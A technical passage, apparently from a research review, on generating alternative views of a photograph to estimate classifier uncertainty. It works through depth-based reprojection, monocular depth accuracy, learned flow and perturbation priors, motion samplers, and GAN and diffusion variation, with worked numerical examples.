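1. Estimate a depth Z for every pixel. The result is a depth map, which is a second picture with distances in place of colours.
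2. Lift each pixel to a point P in space, with X = (u − c_x)·Z/f, Y = (v − c_y)·Z/f and Z as its coordinates.
3. Move the camera. In the new camera's coordinates the point is P′ = RP + t, where R is a rotation and t a shift.
4. Project the point back onto a picture, at u′ = f·X′/Z′ + c_x and v′ = f·Y′/Z′ + c_y.
5. Paint the pixel's colour there. Where two points land on the same spot, keep the nearer one, and where none lands, fill the gap.

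Suppose the camera steps to the right by a distance B without turning. Every point then has X′ = X − B and an unchanged Z, so its pixel moves to the left by

f·B / Z

With a focal length of 500 pixels and a step of 0.05 m, a cup 1 m away moves by 500 × 0.05 / 1 = 25 pixels. A wall 2 m away moves by 12.5 pixels, and a hill a kilometre away by 0.025. This difference is called parallax. The cup shifts 12.5 pixels relative to the wall, covering a strip of it on the left and uncovering an equally wide strip on the right. The original picture has no colours for the uncovered strip. The simplest way to fill it is to extend the wall next to it, but Javadi and colleagues use an image generator.

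Other movements depend on depth to different degrees. If the camera only turns, t is zero and all three coordinates of P′ are proportional to Z, which cancels in step 4. A turn of 2 degrees therefore shifts the middle of this picture by about 17 pixels (500 × tan 2°) at any distance, and reveals nothing that was hidden behind other objects. This is why the flat board models turns well. It also models any movement well when everything is far away, as in an aerial photograph from a great height. But a step forward enlarges near things more than far ones. Moving 0.05 m closer makes the cup 5.3% larger and the wall 2.6% larger, while rescaling a flat picture enlarges both equally.

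Step 5 also assumes that a surface has the same colour from every direction, which is roughly true of matt paint but not of polished metal. As a real camera moves, the highlight on a kettle slides over its surface, but reprojection keeps the highlight at the same point on the kettle. Reprojection also keeps the original lighting, so it covers only the part of nuisance variation that comes from the camera's position.

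### The views in the Wellington experiments

Tsuei and colleagues used this procedure on Objectron, a collection of phone videos in which a person moves the phone around an object such as a chair or a shoe. They made the depth maps by depth completion, in which a network takes the picture and measured distances at a few scattered points and fills in the rest. They used only points from the anchor image and no other frames. For some scenes the network predicted only relative depth and copied the measured values on top, which left the depth map full of specks. They removed the specks with a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood.

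They then moved the virtual camera by 5% of the picture's mean depth along all three axes and turned it by up to 2 degrees about each, to make 20 views. For a mean depth of 1 m, the sideways step is the 0.05 m of the cup example. Scaling the step to the depth helps when the depth map is wrong by a constant factor, because the step is then wrong by the same factor and f·B/Z doesn't change. The drawback is that the physical step varies from picture to picture, from 5 cm for a shoe at 1 m to a metre for a street scene with a mean depth of 20 m.

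A sideways step of 5% changes the viewing angle of an object at the mean depth by only about 3 degrees. The people filming for Objectron swung their phones through much larger angles, so the generated views cover a small part of the range in the real frames. Tsuei and colleagues call the experiment an upper bound on what reconstruction from a single view could achieve for Objectron, since an ordinary photograph has no measured points. But the bound applies to the quality of the depth, and wider camera movements might have given different results.

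Tsuei and colleagues' other collection, ImageNetVid-Robust, has no measured points, so they tried monocular depth estimation, in which a network infers depth from a single picture. Their network, from 2019, had been trained on street scenes filmed from a car, and it predicted nearly the same depth everywhere. When Z is constant, every pixel shifts by the same f·B/Z, so the generated views looked like a flat picture seen at a slant. They concluded that single-image depth would not work on these videos without further training, and left it out of their results for this collection.

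The network may not have been the only cause. The videos come without focal lengths, so Tsuei and colleagues set the focal length to 1 without giving a unit. If the unit was the width of the picture, 1 is an ordinary value. If it was one pixel, moving the camera by 5% of the depth would have shifted a typical point by a twentieth of a pixel, and even a perfect depth map would have produced views that look flat. Tsuei and colleagues also suspect the thick black borders around many frames, which were absent from the network's training data.

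### Better depth from one picture

Depth networks have improved greatly since then, mainly because developers now train them on large mixtures of indoor, outdoor and computer-generated scenes. Accuracy is usually measured as the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for its own network and others, on collections that most of the networks had not trained on. The table compares Depth Pro 2 with its predecessor, Depth Pro. Each pair of figures shows accuracy with the true focal length, then with one that the software estimated from the picture.

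| Collection | Contents | Depth Pro (%) | Depth Pro 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH3D | indoor and outdoor | 46.3 / 41.0 | 97.8 / 91.8 |
| iBims | indoor | 88.1 / 82.9 | 94.4 / 86.6 |
| HAMMER | tabletops | 71.7 / 55.2 | 89.4 / 86.3 |
| KITTI | driving | 84.8 / 82.7 | 98.2 / 87.9 |
| DIODE | indoor and outdoor | 45.4 / 40.6 | 74.2 / 69.2 |
| Booster | shiny and transparent objects | 56.7 / 59.0 | 65.7 / 43.1 |

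Depth Pro 2 had the best average rank of the eleven networks in this comparison, both with and without the true focal length. It also reduces the problem that Tsuei and colleagues had with missing focal lengths. Across six photograph collections, its estimate was within 25% of the true focal length for 88.6% of pictures, compared with 71.7% for Depth Pro. Depth Pro 2 predicts inverse depth multiplied by focal length, f/Z, which is the factor that multiplies B in the parallax formula. When the camera moves sideways, a wrong focal length therefore makes the distances in metres wrong but doesn't affect the shift in pixels.

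An average over pixels can hide complete failures on individual pictures. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, counted such failures for 11 other recent networks on 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes. A network failed on a picture if fewer than half of the pixels were within the factor of 1.25. The lowest failure rate was 7.7% with the true focal length and 11.2% without it.

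Jiang and colleagues also separated errors of scale from errors of shape by multiplying each depth map by the single number that best fitted it to the true depths. In 78.8% of the failures, only the overall scale was wrong. The correction eliminated 98.3% of the failures, and all but one of the networks then had at least 95% of pixels within the factor of 1.25.

This helps with generating views, because errors of scale cancel when steps are set as a share of the mean depth, as in the Wellington experiments. After the correction, the average error was about 5% for most of the networks, which changes a 25-pixel shift by a little over one pixel. Imitating a hand that wobbles by 5 cm does require the right scale, because halving every distance in the depth map doubles every shift. No one has reported how the newer networks do on ImageNetVid-Robust, the videos on which the 2019 network failed,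 and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues include them.

### From depth map to finished scene

Software can now also do the lifting, painting and gap filling in one pass. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (Mescheder, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents SHARP, a network that turns one photograph into about 1.2 million Gaussians, which are soft-edged coloured blobs in space. Each blob is described by 14 numbers that give its position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. The blobs overlap and blend, so the result has fewer cracks than a cloud of separate points. SHARP starts from the depth map of the original Depth Pro, places a blob on each surface point, then corrects each blob's 14 numbers.

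Mescheder and colleagues trained SHARP on computer-generated scenes and real photographs. The generated scenes came with true second views, which SHARP learned to reproduce. The real photographs had no second view, so the researchers had SHARP render one, then trained it to reproduce the original photograph from that rendering.

Mescheder and colleagues compared generated views with real photographs from the same position, mainly using perceptual distances such as LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network responds to two pictures (lower is better). On ScanNet++, a collection of indoor scenes, SHARP scored 0.154 and the best earlier method 0.227. SHARP also did better on ETH3D, with 0.554 against 0.651, but its views there were much further from the real photographs. LPIPS does not measure whether a classifier would give both pictures the same label, and Mescheder and colleagues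 did not test any classifiers.

Speed matters because each uncertainty estimate needs many views. SHARP builds the scene in under a second on one graphics processor and then renders about 100 views per second, so 20 views add about a fifth of a second. Some of the generator-based methods need minutes. However, SHARP's views have to stay close to the original camera position. Mescheder and colleagues designed it for a viewer who shifts posture in a headset rather than walks around the scene, and they leave sharp pictures from distant positions to future work. The camera steps in the Wellington experiments are within this range, but a phone swinging around a chair moves well beyond it.

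### Where the depth is still wrong

Scale is still the most common error in depths given in metres, and it depends on what the picture contains. Jiang and colleagues note that a blank wall in a photograph may be 1 m or 5 m away. Most of the HAMMER pictures on which at least six of the networks failed show an empty table. In pairs of pictures that differ only in whether there are objects on the table, adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. Depth Pro 2, which was not among the 11, has a much higher average accuracy on HAMMER than most, but Hu and colleagues do not report how many individual pictures it fails on. Errors of shape are rarer and concentrated in certain settings. On the driving collection DDAD, 35% of the depth maps had more than a tenth of their pixels wrong even after correction for scale, compared with 3% to 6% on five of the other six collections.

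Glass and mirrors have no single correct depth, since a pixel on a window shows both the pane and the room behind it. A network that has to give one number may settle on an average. If the pane is 1 m away and the wall behind it 5 m, the average is 3 m, where there is nothing, and the pixel will move at the wrong speed for either. Mescheder and colleagues found that a fixed depth network can degrade the generated views for this reason, particularly on transparent and reflective surfaces, so they let SHARP adjust its depth during training to whatever gives the best picture. Booster, the collection of shiny and transparent objects, is also one of Depth Pro 2's weakest datasets. With the true focal length, Depth Pro 2 got 65.7% of Booster's pixels right, while DAGE, another recent network, got 76.4%. The lower figure of 43.1% is largely due to the estimated focal length, so it is weak evidence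 of how Depth Pro 2 handles glass.

Thin parts such as whiskers, bicycle spokes and chair legs move correctly only if the edges in the depth map lie exactly on the edges of the objects. If they are a few pixels off, a strip of wall moves with the cat, or part of an ear stays behind on the wall. Hu and colleagues measured edges with an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the network finds. Depth Pro 2 had the best average rank of 22 networks on single pictures, yet it scored only 20.5 out of 100 on iBims and 21.9 on Middlebury, the two collections of real photographs, compared with 19.5 and 7.9 for Depth Pro. A torn edge in the generated view could therefore change the answer of a classifier that relies on an animal's outline, and the change would count as scene uncertainty even though no real camera position would produce that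 edge.

Even a few real distance measurements help. On 26 driving sequences, Javadi and colleagues replaced the single-image depth in an existing view generator with depth from radar, which covered only 0.02% of the pixels. They filled in the rest by Gaussian process regression, which estimates each missing depth from nearby readings and also returns a variance that grows where readings are scarce. They excluded pixels with too large a variance from the reprojection, leaving gaps rather than placing guesses in the wrong position. LPIPS against the real video frames fell from 0.580 to 0.444 with radar, and to 0.423 with laser measurements covering 0.52% of the pixels.

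The gain in depth accuracy was less impressive. The radar-based depth had a root-mean-square error of 0.92 in the logarithm of depth, or a factor of about 2.5, barely better than the 0.94 of one single-image network. The network that the radar-based method replaced had an error of 2.23, but Jiang and colleagues describe it as recovering shape without a metric scale, so much of the improvement in the pictures may come from getting the scale right. Scale mattered in these tests because the camera followed its recorded path in metres, so errors of scale did not cancel.

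A more accurate depth map cannot fill in surfaces that were hidden from the camera. The strip of wall to the right of the cup has no pixels in the original photograph. SHARP predicts a second layer of depth partly to fill such regions, but it makes only one prediction per photograph. If it predicts a plain wall, all 20 views show a plain wall, whatever was really behind the cup.

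## Learning which changes are plausible for a given picture

A depth map determines how pixels shift when the camera moves, but not which movements are likely. Tsuei and colleagues chose the movements by hand. A conditional prior replaces these choices with a distribution learned from other scenes, which describes how likely each change is for a given picture.

### Scoring a proposed motion

Optical flow can describe a change as the displacement of every pixel between two pictures. For a picture 224 pixels on a side, that takes 224 × 224 × 2 = 100,352 numbers. Reprojection calculates a flow from depth and camera movement. With a learned distribution of flows, software could move the pixels directly, without a depth map.

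*Conditional Prior Networks for Optical Flow* (Yang and Soatto, 2018) illustrates the idea with a picture of a car. The car's pixels may move right because the car is driving, or left because the camera is moving right. The whole picture may also slide as one piece if it is a photograph of a photograph. The usual assumption that neighbouring pixels mostly move together allows all three motions equally, although the last is rare in practice.

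They wanted a better assumption for a specific job, which was to train a network to estimate the flow f between two given pictures, I₁ and I₂. By Bayes' rule,

log P(f | I₁, I₂) = log P(I₂ | I₁, f) + log P(f | I₁) + constant

The first term on the right measures how well moving the pixels by f turns one picture into the other. On a blank wall, many flows do this equally well, so the choice between them depends on the second term, the conditional prior. Older priors were based on edges in brightness, so they could not distinguish the edge of a shadow from the edge of an object.

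A Conditional Prior Network consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a flow into a shorter list of numbers, called a code. The decoder receives the code and the picture I, and tries to rebuild the flow. The score of a flow is

Q(f | I) = exp(−‖decoder(I, encoder(f)) − f‖²)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows. The picture already contains the outlines of objects, so the code only needs to describe how each object moves.

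Suppose a picture is four pixels wide, with a cup on the left two pixels and a wall on the right two, and pixels can move only sideways. The encoder keeps the displacements of the two outermost pixels, and the decoder copies each one across its object. The flow (2, 2, 1, 1) is encoded as (2, 1) and decoded without error, so Q = 1. The flow (2, 1, 2, 1), which moves the two pixels of each object by different amounts, has the same code, so it is also decoded as (2, 2, 1, 1). That is off by one at two pixels, so Q = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14.

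The network needs a bottleneck because a code with room for all four numbers would let it reconstruct every flow exactly, giving every flow a score of 1. In a true probability distribution, the probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others. Yang and Soatto leave this normalization out of their training objective, so the short code has to keep the score from being high everywhere. They also keep the picture out of the encoder, because a short code for both would lose details of the picture, and the score would no longer approximate P(f | I).

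The training procedure searches for the right code length:

1. Start with a long code.
2. Train both networks together until the average squared error stops falling.
3. If the error is above 0.5, stop. Otherwise shorten the code and return to step 2.

The stopping rule seems backwards because it is met only when the reconstruction becomes bad enough. Yang and Soatto tried only powers of two and chose a code length of 128, measured in filters of the encoder's last layer. This made the code 1.5% of the size of the flow.

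The score worked well for its intended purpose. Yang and Soatto used it to train a flow network on driving videos without any true flows. The network's average error on the KITTI 2012 driving collection was 3.8 pixels, compared with 4.1 for FlowNet2, a more complex network trained on true flows from other collections. FlowNet2 was much more accurate on scenes from an animated film.

The prior was trained on Flying Chairs, a collection of about 22,000 artificial pairs of pictures. Each pair shows chairs pasted onto a photograph, with the chairs and background shifted, turned and stretched as flat shapes between the first picture and the second. The prior could therefore learn which pixels tend to move together, but not how near and far surfaces shift when a camera moves through a room.

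### From a score to samples

Conditional Prior Networks score a flow they are given but do not generate flows, although Tsuei and colleagues, who propose them as a source of alternative views, describe them as generating a distribution of flows. Yang and Soatto decided against generative models because those need sampling to estimate the probability of a given flow, and they wanted a score that other software could compute directly and differentiate.

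Decoding a random code with the picture may not produce a sensible flow, because the training does not specify how codes are distributed. One would first have to encode many real flows and fit a distribution to their codes, and that distribution would have to depend on the picture. For example, if the camera moves sideways, the code (2, 1) suits a cup in front of a wall because the nearer object moves further, while (1, 2) would put the cup behind the wall.

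The alternative is a Markov chain, which starts from some flow f and repeatedly proposes a small random change to it. It accepts the new flow f′ with probability

min(1, Q(f′ | I) / Q(f | I))

and otherwise keeps the old one. The missing normalization cancels in the ratio. A step from a score of 1 to a score of 0.14 would succeed 14% of the time, and in the long run the chain would visit flows in proportion to their scores. Each step requires running both networks, though, and random changes to 100,352 numbers mostly break objects apart, so the chain would have to move in tiny steps.

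A deeper problem is that Q measures how well the network can rebuild a flow, not how often such a flow occurs. In the four-pixel example, every flow of the form (a, a, b, b) gets a score of 1, whether the cup moves by two pixels or two thousand. A real network would probably rebuild very large displacements badly because it saw none in training, but nothing in the training ensures that the score falls at the right rate as displacements grow. Even a perfect chain could therefore draw movements in the wrong proportions, which would distort the count of labels.

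Tsuei and colleagues left the experiment to future work and noted that no one had tried sampling from a Conditional Prior Network. No later paper appears to have tried it.

### Learning changes from pairs of pictures

A conditional variational autoencoder learns the distribution of codes together with the decoder. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used one to learn changes that no simple formula describes, such as a change of lighting. They trained it on pairs consisting of a picture x and an altered version x̃ of the same picture or scene. It has three parts:

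- The encoder receives both pictures and returns a bell-shaped distribution of codes, q(z | x, x̃).
- The prior network receives only x and returns another such distribution, p(z | x).
- The decoder g(z, x) receives a code and the original picture, and produces an altered picture.

Training maximizes

E_q[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x))

where E_q is the average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. Apart from a constant, the first term is minus half the squared difference between the decoder's picture and the real x̃. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the one predicted from x alone, and is zero when they match. If both have the same width and their centres are two standard deviations apart in one dimension, the penalty is ½ × 2² = 2 nats. Like the bottleneck in a Conditional Prior Network, the penalty discourages the encoder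 from simply copying the answer into the code. For a new picture there is no x̃, so the software drops the encoder and draws codes from the prior network's distribution.

Wong and Kolter limit the codes to a ball. If μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and width that the prior network returns, the allowed pictures are

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

The radius ε is chosen to be just large enough to contain the encoder's central code for every pair in a held-out set. For corrupted pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the radius was 28, although half of the central codes were within 3.9. A few extreme pairs therefore determine how much change the radius allows.

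They propose two criteria for a good set. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain a close match for the real altered picture. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires that a random draw from the set be likely enough to produce that picture.

Their two theorems link these criteria to the training objective. According to the first theorem, if the reconstruction error and the KL divergence are small for a pair, a ball of known radius contains a code that reproduces the altered picture closely. The main step of the proof uses an average: if the encoder's codes have an average error of 0.09, for example, the region holding 90% of them must include a code with an error of at most 0.09/0.9 = 0.10. The second theorem also bounds the average error over random draws, but the bound grows exponentially with the KL divergence and the radius, so it can be very loose.

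Neither theorem rules out an occasional bizarre picture. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that forms a narrow spike, with height a and width proportional to 1/a². As a increases, the average error shrinks towards zero while the largest error grows without limit.

### What the two errors show

Wong and Kolter measured both properties on test pictures. They searched the ball for the code with the lowest error, then averaged the error over random codes. The errors are squared differences per pixel.

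| Collection | Learned changes | Error of best code | Average error of random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | rotation, size and position | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Multi-Illumination, indoor photographs | 25 lightings | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The random codes have five to eight times the error of the best code. Wong and Kolter consider some gap desirable, because a random draw should often show a change other than the one in the test picture.

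The best-code error and the average error cannot together confirm that changes occur in the right proportions, which a Wellington posterior requires. Suppose a lamp is on in half of the photographs of a room, and one pixel is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. A generator that produces both states equally often has a best-code error of 0 and an average error of ½. A generator that always makes the pixel grey, at 0.5, is useless but has an average error of only ¼, and only its best-code error, also ¼, is worse than the first generator's. A generator that turns the lamp on in 90% of its draws has the wrong proportions but the same two errors as the first. Its average error is 0.1 for photographs with the lamp on and 0.9 for the rest, which gives ½ overall, and its best-code error is still 0.

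Training networks on the draws gives some indirect evidence about the quality of the draws. A classifier trained on draws from the CIFAR-10 set got 90.5% of corrupted test pictures right, compared with 87.7% for one trained directly on the corrupted pictures. On three kinds of damage that were absent from training, the figures were 89.6% and 85.0%. For lighting, training on the real photographs worked better. A network that labels the material at each pixel scored 45.2% after training on the photographs and 41.5% after training on draws.

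Wong and Kolter also came close to computing a Wellington posterior, although they don't describe it that way. In randomized smoothing, they add noise to a picture's code, decode 10,000 altered pictures, classify them and count the labels. If the most common label has a share p, it remains the most common when the code moves by less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1.22, certifying a distance of 2.7 requires a share of about 98.7%. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 66.1% of pictures were correctly labeled and certified at this distance, so at most about 1.3% of the labels for each of them differed from the most common one under this noise. These classifiers had trained on the same kind of noise, so an ordinary classifier would probably do worse.

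### Sampling motion from one picture

Since 2025, several groups have built models that draw plausible motions from a single picture. Boduljak, Karazija and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens Next*, did for motion what Conditional Prior Networks leave out, and fitted a distribution to the codes. Their autoencoder compresses the paths of a grid of points over 16 to 30 frames. A second network then learns which codes suit a picture, using a method called flow matching, which is unrelated to optical flow. During training, the software mixes a real code z₁ with random noise z₀,

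z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁

and the network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from the mixture, the value of t and the picture. For a new picture, the software starts from fresh noise, follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a code, and decodes that code into motion. Different noise leads to different motion.

Other models return the probabilities directly. *What If* (Baumann, Stracke and colleagues, 2025) predicts a mixture of bell-shaped distributions for the movement of each point. In one example, a cat's paw rests on a hand that moves down, and the model gives two likely outcomes, one where the paw follows the hand and one where it stays in place. Sampling each point separately could move half of the paw down and leave the other half behind, so the model samples the movement of one point, treats it as known, and then predicts the next.

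*Schrödinger's Cat* (Phan, Wiese and Ommer, 2026) provides both kinds of output. One decoder jointly samples consistent paths for all points. Another takes under a millisecond to give the probability that a point will be in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid over the picture at a given time. The entropy of these probabilities measures uncertainty about where an object will go. This differs from scene entropy, because a cat may run in any direction and still be labelled "cat" every time.

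*ProbDiffFlow* (2025) works in the opposite order. It first uses an image generator to produce several possible future frames, then uses an existing network to estimate the flow to each. This avoids new training, but the flow step is unnecessary for testing a classifier, which could label the generated frames directly. The other models produce motion rather than pictures, so using them would still require moving the pixels and filling the areas this uncovers.

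### One recorded future per picture

A video shows only one of the ways a scene could have developed. A model has to infer the alternatives from similar pictures in which something else happened, and it may instead memorize the recorded outcome. In *JTT*, Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated scenes of colliding objects. A simulator can restart from the same picture with different initial velocities, which the picture does not show. The test set, from the 2025 work, has 16 scenes with 64 versions each.

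The table shows three of their measures, where lower is better. The first compares the whole distribution of generated motions for a picture with the distribution of simulated motions. The second is the error of the closest match between generated and simulated motions. The third measures whether solid objects keep their shape. Track2Act and GPTF are other motion generators. The top row applies the same measures to simulated motions instead of generated ones.

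| Model | Distribution mismatch | Closest-match error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motions | 8,845 | 110.9 | 6.7 |
| Track2Act | 22,509 | 250.8 | 15.8 |
| *What Happens Next* | 17,838 | 127.0 | 14.1 |
| GPTF | 17,786 | 95.6 | 14.6 |
| JTT, small | 15,695 | 135.9 | 6.8 |
| JTT, large | 17,437 | 130.4 | 6.8 |

JTT keeps objects almost as rigid as the simulator does, but even the small version falls far short of the full range of motions. GPTF has a lower closest-match error than the real motions but distorts objects twice as much, so closeness to a recorded result is a poor sign of realism.

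The large version of JTT does worse than the small one on the first measure because it memorizes more. In a variant that Boduljak and Lan's team followed through training, the large model had the best distribution score of three sizes after 50,000 steps and the worst after 130,000. By then its shape error was 5.3, lower than the simulator's, but its motions for each picture had converged towards a single outcome. If such a model supplied the 20 views for a Wellington posterior, the views would be nearly identical, and the non-mode share would be close to zero however fragile the classifier was. Ordinary video would not expose this fault, because each clip records only one outcome, and a model that had memorized that outcome could even score best.

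### Which changes the training data contain

The methods need different data, and the data determine which changes they can learn.

| Method | One training example | Amount | Changes it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Soatto | a picture and the true flow to the next one | about 22,000 artificial pairs | flat movements of chairs and backgrounds |
| Wong and Kolter, damage | a picture and a damaged copy | 50,000 pictures, 12 copies each | blur, weather, digital damage |
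| Wong and Kolter, lighting | two photographs of one scene | about 1,000 scenes, 25 lightings each | lighting |
| Phan and colleagues | a video with automatically tracked points | 20 million videos | movement over time |

True flow is the scarcest of these. Yang and Soatto note that the KITTI collections had it for only 394 pairs of pictures. Tracking software can label any video, so the newer models could train on a great many, but they also learn the tracking errors. Pairs of photographs require someone to return to the scene or change the light, though this may not have to be done often. When Wong and Kolter gave their model a single altered copy of each digit instead of a fresh one each time, the best-code error stayed at about 0.1 and the average error rose only from 0.54 to 0.61.

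Learning is harder when neither picture in a pair is the original, as with two photographs taken under different conditions. When Wong and Kolter paired damaged CIFAR-10 pictures only with each other, the average error rose from 0.029 to 0.038. Some image generators learn from unpaired pictures, but their training does not show which changes leave a scene intact.

Most of the video models predict how objects move, not how the camera moves, so they learn the wrong kind of movement for this purpose. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (Baumann, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) can generate thousands of futures quickly, but it assumes a fixed camera and uses 95 test videos chosen to exclude changes of viewpoint. The 2025 model with the paw and the hand was trained on videos from moving cameras as well, because discarding them would have left too little data. One of its inputs indicates whether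 the camera is still, so one could in principle request motion from a moving camera.

The closest existing test uses street scenes filmed from a car. The average squared error of *What Happens Next* over eight draws per clip was less than half that of a video generator trained further on the same scenes. But each clip has only one recorded outcome, so the test can't show whether the draws cover the right range of camera movements.

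Suitable videos would show a still scene from a moving camera. Objectron, which Tsuei and colleagues used for their depth experiments, consists of such videos, and they set aside 5,000 of them for training. In nearly all the videos, the camera circles an object at a similar height and distance, so a prior trained on them would learn that particular pattern of camera movement.

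## Varying a picture inside an image generator

An image generator creates a new picture rather than moving the pixels of the original, as depth maps and flows do, so it can also change the light, turn an object or replace a background. It needs no model of distance or motion, but it doesn't guarantee that the new picture shows the same scene.

The two relevant kinds of generator are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. After training, the generator makes pictures without the discriminator, and similar codes produce similar pictures. To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to photographs and a network learns to estimate the added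 noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little at a time.

### Finding the code behind a photograph

A GAN generates a picture from a code, so varying a photograph first requires finding a code that reproduces it, which is called inversion. In *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021), Chai, Zhu and colleagues inverted photographs using StyleGAN2, a GAN that builds a picture in stages, with a separate block of the code controlling each stage. The first four blocks ("coarse") mostly affect pose and shape, and the last ones ("fine") mostly affect colour. The researchers did not change the middle six because doing so can change the identity of the object. Their procedure has five steps.

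1. Shift the photograph x so that the object is in the middle, because GANs tend to generate centred objects.
2. Use an encoder network to guess a code.
3. Adjust the code w over 500 rounds to bring the generated picture G(w) closer to x. The difference to be reduced is the pixel difference plus LPIPS, and a penalty keeps the code near the encoder's guess.
4. Make N altered versions of the resulting code w\*, and generate a picture from each.
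5. Classify the photograph and the generated pictures, and combine the results.

They tried three ways of altering the code. The simplest adds Gaussian noise of size σ to it. With σ = 0 this returns the reconstruction, and with a large σ it returns a picture that has little to do with the photograph. Another way uses principal directions, the directions in which random codes vary most. The software picks one of the top 20 at random and computes

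w̃ = w\* + βλ_d v_d

where v_d is the direction, λ_d measures how much codes vary along it, and β is a random number between −σ and σ. Style mixing makes larger changes. It replaces either the coarse or the fine blocks with those of a random code and keeps the rest.

If C is the classifier's output, the combined output is

(1 − α)C(x) + (α/N)[C(G(w̃₁)) + … + C(G(w̃_N))]

The weight α is the value that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of labelled pictures. With α = 0.5 and 31 generated views, the photograph counts as much as all 31 views together.

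Chai and colleagues tested this on three types of car and 12 breeds of cat.

| Task | Pictures classified | Classifier's training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | one crop of the photograph | photographs | 95.8 |
| Cars | many crops | photographs | 96.6 |
| Cars | many crops and generated views | photographs | 96.9 |
| Cars | many crops and generated views | also generated pictures | 97.9 |
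| Cats | photograph | photographs | 92.3 |
| Cats | photograph | also generated pictures | 93.2 |
| Cats | photograph and generated views | also generated pictures | 93.3 |

For cars, the generated views added 0.3 points to what simple crops achieved. The jump to 97.9% also required further training on generated pictures. For cats, the views did not help a classifier trained only on photographs, and nearly all of the later gain came from the further training. Across 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling, the views improved average accuracy by a fraction of a point, about as much as small shifts and crops did. In a comparison on 12 of these questions, every way of altering the code improved accuracy on the pictures used to choose α, but only style mixing of the fine blocks did so reliably on new pictures.

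The method was slow and suited few kinds of images. Step 3 took 30 to 45 seconds per photograph on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, inversion lost so much detail that accuracy fell substantially, and the generated views were of little use. StyleGAN2 works best on a single type of object, and even then it could not recover fine textures, ornate backgrounds or unusual poses.

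### Accuracy is not uncertainty

These results are about accuracy. Chai and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between the views identifies wrong answers, or whether it matches the disagreement between real photographs of the same car. There are also reasons to doubt that views chosen for accuracy would work for estimating uncertainty.

The classifiers were less accurate on reconstructions than on photographs. A small weight α can hide poor views by limiting their effect on the result, but a count of labels has no such limit. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "SUV" but labels its reconstruction, and all 20 altered versions of it, "sedan". The non-mode share is zero, although inversion alone changed the label. Classifying the unaltered reconstruction G(w\*) as well would reveal this change with little extra computation.

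The alterations can also change which object or person is shown. Style mixing of the fine blocks can repaint a car, which gives a picture of a different car. Coarse changes to a face do not always preserve the person's identity. Repainting a car does no harm if the aim is to decide between "SUV" and "sedan", since both cars have the same label, but the Wellington posterior excludes differences between cars.

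Chai and colleagues wanted variations that do not cross the classifier's boundaries between categories. That aim conflicts with estimating uncertainty, which requires knowing how often ordinary changes cross those boundaries.

Tsuei and colleagues tried the same method for the Wellington posterior, using noise and principal directions in the coarse blocks. They used a StyleGAN2 trained on cat faces for the ImageNetVid-Robust videos, which show many kinds of animals and vehicles, and one trained on cars for Objectron, which has no car category. Only the pictures of cats came out well. In the generated version of one Objectron picture, a motorcycle in front of a parked car disappeared and the car became more prominent.

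When the generator cannot draw an object, such as a motorcycle, inversion still returns the closest picture it can find, and the label of that picture is then irrelevant to the object. Tsuei and colleagues judged the resulting estimates so poor that they omitted them from their results table, and they left training the generators on the right objects to future work. Their attempt therefore does not show how well the method would work with a suitable generator.

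### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model can vary a photograph without a search for its code. The software adds some noise to the photograph and lets the network remove it. Because the noise has destroyed some of the detail, the network has to invent a replacement, and different noise leads to different details. After t steps of adding noise, the picture is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · η

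where x₀ is the photograph, η is random noise and a_t falls from one towards zero as t increases. At a_t = 0.81, for example, the mixture contains 0.9 times the photograph and 0.44 times the noise.

Adding more noise lets the new picture differ more from the old one, and past a certain level the subject of the picture changes abruptly. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran this procedure on ImageNet photographs with a model that receives no labels. They stopped adding noise at different points along a scale of 1,000 steps, removed the noise, and compared a classifier's logits for the old and new pictures. With little noise, only small features changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. About halfway along the scale, the similarity of the logits dropped sharply because the new pictures showed different things.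 *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which used CLIP's descriptions of the pictures, places the change of category at 0.6 to 0.7 of the scale.

Small features often remained when the category changed. In one example, a leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another, a car's headlights became the armrests of a sofa. Similar texture and colour are therefore weak evidence that two pictures show the same object.

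Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden change with a simplified model of pictures. In this model, a category determines a set of large parts, each part determines smaller parts, and so on down to the pixels. They can calculate the best possible noise removal exactly for such pictures. When there are many levels, the chance of recovering the category drops abruptly at one amount of noise, while the chance of recovering the small parts declines smoothly.

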